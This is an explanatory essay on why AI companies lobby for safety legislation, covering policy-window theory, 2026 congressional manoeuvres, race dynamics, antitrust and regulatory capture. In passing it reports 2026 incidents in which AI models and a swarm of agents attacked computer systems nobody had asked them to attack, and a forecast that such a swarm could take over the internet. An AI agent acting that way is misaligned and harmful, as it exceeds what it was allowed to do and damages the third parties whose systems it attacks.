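# Why AI Companies Call for Legislation, and What They Want the Law to Contain

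## What a policy window is, and who is asking for AI laws

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules for the few laboratories building the most capable AI systems, and to do so before it adjourned.

In political science, a policy window is a short period in which a stalled proposal can become law because attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the idea its standard form in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which examines how issues reach the federal government and why most never do. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis estimate that Kingdon's work has been cited over 30,000 times,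 and they found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied his theory in earnest.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three separate streams, each moving at its own speed, which somebody has to bring together. He was arguing against the view that in government, officials notice a problem, experts work out the options and a politician picks the best one. He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In that model, people often have a favourite solution first and then look for a problem to fit it.

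The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to regard as the government's business. According to *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022), this usually happens when an indicator such as the crime rate worsens, an existing programme visibly fails, or a focusing event occurs. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws public and official attention to a problem. For AI, the obvious candidates are the incidents of 2026 in which models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found that such an event does not open a policy window by itself. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises his finding that much depends on whether the cause is clear, whether the public already cared, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

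The policy stream consists of proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists circulate and amend ideas for years in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, list his criteria for which proposals survive. A proposal has to be workable and affordable, fit specialists' values, be tolerable to the public, and have some chance of winning support from elected politicians. Attention can jump to a new problem within days, while a workable law takes far longer to write, so advocates prepare proposals before the problem gets attention. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep their attention on a problem only when they know that a solution already exists.

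The politics stream consists of elections, changes of majority, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood". The mood on AI looks favourable to legislation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. But polls are a weak guide to what Congress will do. In a 2024 study that Signé describes, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced policymakers' agendas when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

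Kingdon called joining the streams "coupling". A policy entrepreneur, which can be a person or an organisation, does this by keeping a proposal ready and attaching it to a problem when a window opens. Herweg and colleagues state that windows open only in the problem stream, for example through a crisis, or in the politics stream, for example through an election. An entrepreneur therefore cannot open one by drafting a good bill, which is part of the policy stream.

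OpenAI's post closely fits the pattern. The company already had a proposal, its "Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", and Lehane attached it to a recent jump in what AI models could do. But OpenAI also built some of those models, and its chief scientist had just published a warning about the pace of progress. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose work Signé also reviews, use the term "super policy entrepreneurs" for large technology companies that operate in all three streams at once, helping to define the problem, supplying the solution and paying for the politics. They think corporate interests drive this activity more than innovation does.

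A policy window can close because the problem appears to have gone away, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people decide that nothing is going to happen, or no single proposal emerges from the competing ones. Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, reproduces this list from Kingdon's book. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that many windows open but most close before anyone uses them.

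Kingdon's theory explains how a subject gets onto the government's agenda, but not how it becomes law. Herweg and colleagues therefore describe a second, "decision" window, during which an elected politician has to build a majority through concessions and package deals. In September 2026, one week after Lehane declared the window open, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was "essentially shut" for action before the November elections. Both descriptions can be right, because AI safety had reached the agenda but nobody had assembled the votes to pass a law.

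Researchers in this field also use the same terms without agreeing on definitions, according to an earlier review that DeLeo and colleagues quote. If specialists struggle to agree on when a window is open, a company's announcement that one is open should count as both a judgement and advocacy.

### How Congress makes a law, and how it fails to

Most bills succeed or fail in committee. The important committee for AI safety in 2026 was the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Senators and their staff negotiate there, largely in private, while hearing from companies and campaigners. These talks are not binding. The negotiators may circulate a discussion draft, the text of a possible bill that no member has formally introduced, to hear objections early.

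In mid-September 2026, senators were debating a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft also included a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Terms in a draft show what negotiators were willing to discuss, but they can be dropped from the next version.

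After a bill leaves committee, majorities in both the House and the Senate must pass identical text. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, which usually requires support from both parties. The Senate can skip these votes by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill immediately, without a recorded vote, and it passes unless any senator objects.

Two senators turned to the procedure for AI bills that September. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a request for 16 September on a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies, not the government. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for consent to a bill that did not yet have a number. It would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with enforceable standards and access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected,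 and the bill went no further that day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Senators who make such requests on contested bills rarely expect to succeed, but they do get an opponent to object in public and usually to explain why. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that federal standards also had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

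A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again in the next one. Lehane's call to act before Congress adjourned therefore had a deadline of early January 2027. Between the November election and the start of the next Congress in January, the old Congress can meet in a lame-duck session, in which members who are retiring or have lost their seats still vote. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, wanted the Senate to take up AI then, or earlier if there was a catastrophe. Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would probably be impossible even in the lame-duck session.

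It also came just before control of Congress changed. By early October, industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026).

After a bill passes both houses, the president can sign it or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes cast in each house. If the president does nothing for ten days, excluding Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. In that case the bill dies, which is called a "pocket veto". Bills passed in the last days of a session are especially at risk of this. Donald Trump was leading the opposition to new AI rules in September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Tech CEOs call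 for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026), so the sponsors of any AI safety law needed either his support or enough votes to override a veto.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but Congress can choose how much state law to displace, if any. A federal floor is a national minimum standard that leaves states free to require more. The choice matters in practice because states acted on AI before Congress did. Lehane lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the measures OpenAI has supported, and uses "reverse federalism" to mean getting similar laws passed in several states so that Congress can later adopt them nationally.

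At the start of 2026, the United States had no general federal statute on AI safety. Congress had passed narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, but a president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress, and Donald Trump did so soon after returning to office.

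What remained was mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Developers gave it access to their models by agreement. It had no blocking power, meaning a government's legal authority to stop, delay or reverse a model's release.

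### Four groups

Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI models. By mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for more government oversight, but they did not agree on what form it should take. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee talks. The sceptics, who included Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups, feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

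The companies' public position also varied with the setting. On 29 September Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. On legislation, the signatories said only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", which is much milder than what Lehane had asked for three weeks earlier.

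A second group doubts the companies' motives and thinks commercial advantage explains their calls for regulation better than fear does, since a law can burden smaller rivals or head off a stricter law. These critics usually accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Some people who distrust the companies' motives still support new rules. When Schatz argued for mandatory standards on the Senate floor, he asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really restrain themselves.

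Safety advocates are non-profit groups and researchers outside the companies who campaign for rules against catastrophic AI risks. They share much of the developers' stated alarm but disagree with them about who should write the rules and who should be able to enforce them.

The last group opposes legislating now. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to a bill. Cruz is harder to classify because he warned against legislating "hastily" while working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

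A politician's party does not reliably predict whether they want AI laws. The Missouri Republican Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before release. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

### Dates, May 2023 to December 2026

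- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman asks a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI oversight.
- 15 May 2024: A bipartisan Senate group recommends spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers.
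- 9 September 2026: OpenAI publishes Lehane's post.
- 29 September 2026: Cruz blocks Warner's bill, and Trump and technology executives sign the joint commitment.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- December 2026: AI bills are still pending as members prepare for the Congress that convenes in January.

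## The companies' case: act before AI outruns the institutions

The companies argue first that AI is advancing faster than legislatures can act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared lawmaking to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He accepted that legislatures often have good reasons to be slow, because governments hold grave powers, but he worried that the first policy steps of 2026 were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

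Three months later Lehane wrote of "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI's capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them. His title makes a different claim, about politics.

### Three meanings of "window"

Sometimes the companies mean that political attention will fade. Lehane ends by calling the policy window open "for now". To support this, he would need measurements of attention over time, such as repeated polls or counts of hearings, and comparable cases in which interest collapsed before Congress acted. A single poll showing that people want guardrails cannot establish a trend. The claim also fits poorly with the companies' own forecasts. Amodei expects worse incidents if capabilities keep growing without safeguards, and these would presumably bring the attention back. Lehane would therefore also need to argue that the next opening would come only after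 serious harm, or that a frightened Congress would write a worse law. Both are plausible, but he does not argue for either in any detail.

At other times they mean that capabilities will outgrow the regulators. To support this claim, they would need to show how long it takes to test a model compared with how often new ones appear, and how many people in government can do the testing. They would also need to explain why a late rule could not catch up. Lehane's reason is that he expects developers around the world, including those who release open models, to approach today's frontier. A government can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Delay is easier to correct for models that stay on a company's servers, because Congress could impose next year the tests it didn't impose this year, though the public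 would bear the risk in the meantime.

The third meaning is the congressional calendar. "Congress should act before it adjourns," Lehane wrote. That deadline would matter more if the next Congress were likely to be less willing to act, but the November election suggests it will be more willing. Warner and Schatz, who were pressing for enforceable standards in September, will be in the majority in January. Starting again with new bills would still delay legislation by months. The faster capabilities are growing, the more that delay matters, so the calendar argument depends on the capability argument.

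The distinction also affects what kind of law to pass. If attention is about to fade, Congress should pass whatever bill is ready, which is roughly what Lehane means by "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". If capabilities are outpacing regulators, Congress needs a law that officials can update without new legislation. Lehane asks for that too, but a statute written in a hurry could easily contain fixed technical thresholds that go out of date within a year.

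### The eighteen-month warning

Anthropic had set an earlier deadline on 31 October 2024, when it urged governments in *The case for targeted regulation* to act on AI policy within eighteen months and warned that the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". To show how quickly AI was progressing, it cited SWE-bench, a test made up of real software problems, on which the best score it listed had risen from about 2 per cent to 49 per cent in a year. It wanted fairly modest rules, mainly that developers publish their safety policies and that governments have some way to check whether developers follow them.

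The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By then Congress had not passed a general AI safety law. California and New York had enacted transparency laws for frontier developers, both with Anthropic's support. In the European Union, obligations for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but under an act adopted before the warning.

The forecast was more accurate about capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Amodei wrote in June that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are tools of strategic consequence. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic built the model that bore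 out its forecast, so the forecast was partly a description of the company's own plans.

The claim that the window would close is harder to judge, because Anthropic never said what governments would be unable to do after the deadline. The company does not seem to have thought they had missed their chance. In June 2026, after the deadline, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, much more than Anthropic had asked for in 2024. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the most important ones. That is a reasonable defence of starting with transparency, but it also means that some of the delay was useful, which Anthropic did not allow for in its 2024 warning.

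### Trust, predictability and authority

One reason the companies give for preferring a law to their own promises is trust. Lehane argues that a technical lead will matter little if people, institutions and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and he calls safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the former homeland security official Nick Reese compares AI with airlines, where success means arriving on time and not crashing. The comparison helps explain why a company might want rules for its rivals as well as itself, since one airline's crash can put people off flying with the others.

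But Lehane offers no figures to show that customers are holding back because there is no law, and the market gives some reason to doubt it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the commercial race in September 2026 and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, all without a federal safety statute. Trust may matter more to hospitals or power companies than to programmers, but nobody in this debate has distinguished between these groups of customers.

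Companies may also prefer a known rule to improvised government intervention, which they had some experience of in the summer of 2026. A developer can plan a release around tests it knows a model must pass, but not around a sudden order. This motive is plausible, but the companies' publications contain little evidence for it. The closest statement is Amodei's condition, in June, that any power to block models must cover only four named risks and include protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He was limiting a power he wanted Congress to create, rather than objecting to the powers officials already use.

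The remaining reason is that the public should have a say in decisions about AI. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks, and he wants democratically accountable standards to replace this "private governance". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likewise wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Karpf, who studies political communication and is a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees that the unregulated race is dangerous. But he objects to an industry leader setting the pace, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The companies' practice does not yet match their argument. In the same post that criticizes private governance, Lehane promised to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". He said these would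 complement the law, but until Congress passes one, they are another form of private governance.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Competition is the main reason given in the September statements. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". A company that slows down alone loses customers while its rivals carry on, so the danger hardly changes. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all the companies held back but none gains by going first.

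An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or to go slowly. If they move at the same pace, each earns 10. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Racing also raises the chance of an accident, which would hurt both companies through lawsuits, lost trust and angry governments. In this example, each company that races adds an expected loss of 3 to both.

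| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| **A races** | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by racing whether B goes slowly (11 against 10) or races (4 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both went slowly. A law that makes both go slowly leaves each 6 better off. Neither company has to be careless or dishonest to end up racing, and a sincere appeal to either to slow down would fail.

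The result depends on the numbers, though, and it is easy to find versions in which a binding rule does not help both companies:

- **The danger is small.** If each racing company adds a loss of only 0.5, both get 9 by racing. A rule that costs each of them 2 in delays and paperwork brings them down to 8. In general, the rule pays only if it costs each company less than the two accident losses it removes.
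- **The rule freezes the leader's position.** Suppose A is ahead today but B would catch up in an open race. A slowdown might then leave A with 17 and B with 3. B would have got 4 by racing, so A gains from the law and B loses.
- **A third company is outside the law.** If A and B slow down so much that a foreign rival catches up, takes 4 from each of them and adds its own accident risk of 3, they end up with 3 each, again less than the 4 they got by racing.

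Amodei accepts the last of these limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. His plan therefore depends heavily on the size of that lead.

Court damages could also change the outcome. Suppose that courts made any company that raced pay an expected 2 in extra damages. Racing against a slow rival would then bring 9, less than the 10 from going slowly too, but racing against a racing rival would still bring 2, more than the 1 from going slowly. Each company would now go slowly if it could be sure that the other would. A conditional promise is enough in this case, and at least one market-leading developer has made one. Lawfare, a website on law and national security,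 quotes its statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a promise gives little assurance unless outsiders can check it, so Amodei's plan starts with evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the expected loss from an accident is the least certain of them. Much of the disagreement between the companies and their critics is about that figure. The table also covers only the two companies, so it doesn't show whether a rule that costs them both money, or an arrangement that suits them both, would be good for the public.

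### 12 September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. Since roughly that summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People will be able to check that forecast between March and September 2027.

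He used "pacing" to mean that companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

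Berkowitz records that the heads of three rival laboratories responded the same day. About an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz describes this reply as a shock because Musk had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown, though he had signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released that day, he also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, replied at 7 p.m. and was the most guarded, calling the direction correct but saying that the details "need working through".

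None of the replies that Berkowitz quotes contained a rate, a threshold or a date. Altman went furthest in the following days, calling the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News. The only evidence of Musk's and Hassabis's positions was their agreement with an essay. Still, the statements are some evidence for the collective-action argument, since companies that had raced one another for years said on the same day that they would rather all go more slowly. The statements also fit other explanations, such as Berkowitz's suggestion that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms.

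By November Amodei was asking for more than coordination. His outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included limits on the speed of AI development, though he repeated that stopping development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Does antitrust law forbid a joint slowdown?

Amodei had warned in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or limit output, automatically, or "per se". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

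An agreed slowdown is awkward for antitrust law because the payoff table above also describes a price-fixing cartel. Two shops that both charge high prices earn more than two that undercut each other, yet each is tempted to undercut. The public wants both to undercut, even though the shops then earn less. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like price-fixing from outside, and a court would have to decide whether the safety gain makes a difference.

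The most relevant precedent is discouraging for the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. It held that only Congress can make such an exception. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason why agencies and courts may be unable to weigh safety benefits against lost competition.

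On 18 September four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and want triple damages, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they rely on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses, and that they say the companies made the agreement "in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs take this as a sign that the companies knew the risk. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. A day after that, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had spent several weeks working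 with its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A complaint is only one side's account, and the suit may fail. Section 1 requires an agreement, so companies that merely copy each other do not break it, and praising a rival's essay is very different from agreeing to its terms. But a lawyer for one of these companies would now be very careful about any meeting with rivals on how fast to improve models.

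Much safety work carries less antitrust risk than a slowdown. Developers who share research on safeguards or agree on how to test for dangerous abilities are not limiting what they sell, so courts would probably apply the rule of reason. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A proposal published in Lawfare calls for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue guidance confirming that they will assess good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Most of the Chamber's experts also preferred guidance to an exemption, and one noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not say how many experts replied. Guidance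 would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four consumers.

The companies had little prospect of an antitrust waiver from the Trump administration. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). It is also unclear how much the companies were asking for. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

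### "Agree not to build it"

David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies need no one's permission to slow down. In a post on 12 September, he told OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead and do it, and said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". He also told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. Constantin (2026) describes the post in detail in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

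Sacks is right about a company acting alone. No antitrust rule obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to release a model, so either could delay its next one, and Amodei needed no waiver to bring in outside evaluators. But Sacks told the companies to agree with each other, and section 1 covers agreements between competitors. Six days later, the four consumers sued over an alleged agreement of that kind. Sacks cannot promise that a court would dismiss such a case, and he has no authority over the people who bring one.

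His argument for relying on product liability is stronger than it may look. In the invented example, if racing carried expected damages of more than 3, going slowly would be the better choice whatever the other company did, and no new safety law would be necessary. But damages come only after the harm, and victims have to prove who caused it. A company also cannot pay out more than it is worth, so liability deters least where the possible harm is greatest. From 9 December 2026, Europe's rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not need to prove negligence. This will provide some evidence on how well liability works in the milder cases.

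Sacks does not oppose every law either. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a Bloomberg interview he gave two days after his post. He said that making products safe was a basic duty, not something to offer in exchange for exemptions, but he called transparency and auditing standards a good idea as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

A statute would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would be following a pace set by Congress rather than one they had agreed on with their rivals. They can also lobby for such a law together. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking legislation, even when they hope to gain from it.

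Sacks proposed a test of the companies' sincerity, writing that if they did not slow down voluntarily, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". But failing to slow down would not prove a company insincere, because one that sincerely feared an accident would also keep racing if it expected its rivals to. A better test is whether a company takes steps it can take alone with little sacrifice, such as admitting outside evaluators or publishing its test results, because competition is a poor excuse for refusing those.

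## The self-interest case: raise rivals' costs or head off stricter rules

Economists accused industries of shaping regulation for their own benefit long before Sacks accused AI companies of it. The accusation has two main versions. In one, a company wants a demanding law because it will hurt competitors more than the company itself. In the other, it wants a lenient law because a harsher one might otherwise pass. Critics often accuse AI companies of both, which makes the accusation hard to disprove because it fits demanding and lenient proposals equally well.

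### Control over who may compete

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the American economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He was disputing the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Economists have since associated him with the phrase "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it in the article.

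Stigler thought an industry could want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new competitors, policies that weaken substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. He argued that industries with political power seldom choose cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the profits with existing companies. He therefore expected that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

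He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since the board was created in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely, even though regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year.

Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers had many trucks, where rail journeys were longer on average and so trucks threatened railways less, and where roads were better. These three conditions explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The link to road quality fits a public concern about road damage, so industry interests were only part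 of the explanation even in Stigler's test.

For AI, the theory predicts that leading developers will ask for licences and approvals more readily than for subsidies, and that the resulting rules will slow newcomers. An exemption for AI start-ups is also compatible with the theory, because Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent.

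Fifty years after the article appeared, a reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's defence of a less absolute version of the argument, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. American drug approval requires expensive proof that a medicine works, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Peltzman's version suits AI better because, under it, a safety law can be both useful and anticompetitive.

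### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from regulation even if all its rivals stay in business. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways to harm a competitor. In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up, and hopes to recover the money later. If it raises their costs instead, it can profit immediately. Salop and Scheffman discuss government regulation as one way to do this, and note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the company that wants it.

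Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small ones. The dominant company's profit is px − C(x, a), where p is the price, x its output, C its total cost and *a* the strength of the cost-raising strategy. It sells whatever customers demand beyond what the fringe supplies, so x = D(p) − S(p, a). Raising *a* makes production more expensive for the fringe, so the fringe supplies less and the price rises. If the dominant company's output stays the same, it gains when the price rises by more than its average cost does.

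Suppose a dominant company sells 100 units, and a new standard adds 1 to its cost per unit and 4 to its rivals'. If the price rises by 2, the company earns an extra 100. But if the price rises by only 0.5 because customers can easily do without the product, it earns 50 less. Customers usually lose from this strategy because they pay more. Salop and Scheffman allow an exception when the strategy also makes the product more attractive, and Lehane expects safety rules to do roughly that for AI.

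If self-interest explains AI companies' calls for legislation, leading developers will support duties they already meet. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff they would need for a complex certification process, while start-ups would find the process much harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarks that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. Sacks used the same argument on 30 November against Amodei's outline for a federal law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

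Fixed costs work slightly differently from the costs in the 1983 model. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. An annual audit costs the same however much a company sells, so it does not raise the cost of each extra sale. It harms rivals mainly when it drives them out of the market or keeps them from entering.

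### One audit, three companies

Suppose a law requires a safety audit costing $40 million a year (all figures here are invented). A large developer has annual revenue of $20 billion. A new entrant, with revenue of $400 million, is training a frontier model to compete with it. A start-up earns $10 million from small, specialised models. The table shows the audit's cost as a share of each company's revenue.

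| Who must pay for the audit | Large developer | Frontier entrant | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 0.2% | 10% | 400% |
| Only companies with revenue of $500 million or more | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Only companies that train very large models | 0.2% | 10% | 0 |

If every developer has to pay for the audit, the start-up closes, but the large developer gains little because the start-up was not a serious competitor. It gains more from keeping the entrant out. Suppose that without the audit, the entrant would earn a profit of $30 million a year and take $200 million in profit from the large developer. With the audit, the entrant would lose $10 million, so it stays out. The large developer spends $40 million on the audit and keeps the $200 million in profit, which leaves it $160 million better off.

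A revenue threshold reverses this result. The entrant does not have to pay, so it enters, and the large developer has spent $40 million without keeping anyone out. A threshold based on model size protects the start-up but still excludes the entrant. An exemption for "small companies" is therefore weak evidence against self-interest unless it covers those that could become serious rivals.

The entrant's model may be as dangerous as the large developer's, which is a safety argument for covering it too. The revenue threshold leaves that model without an audit until the company's revenue reaches $500 million. The entrant would then suddenly face a cost equal to 8 per cent of its revenue, which gives it a reason to stay just below the threshold. Congress could avoid both problems by covering every frontier model and charging for the audit in proportion to revenue. A large developer that wanted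 safety but didn't want to exclude rivals should find this acceptable.

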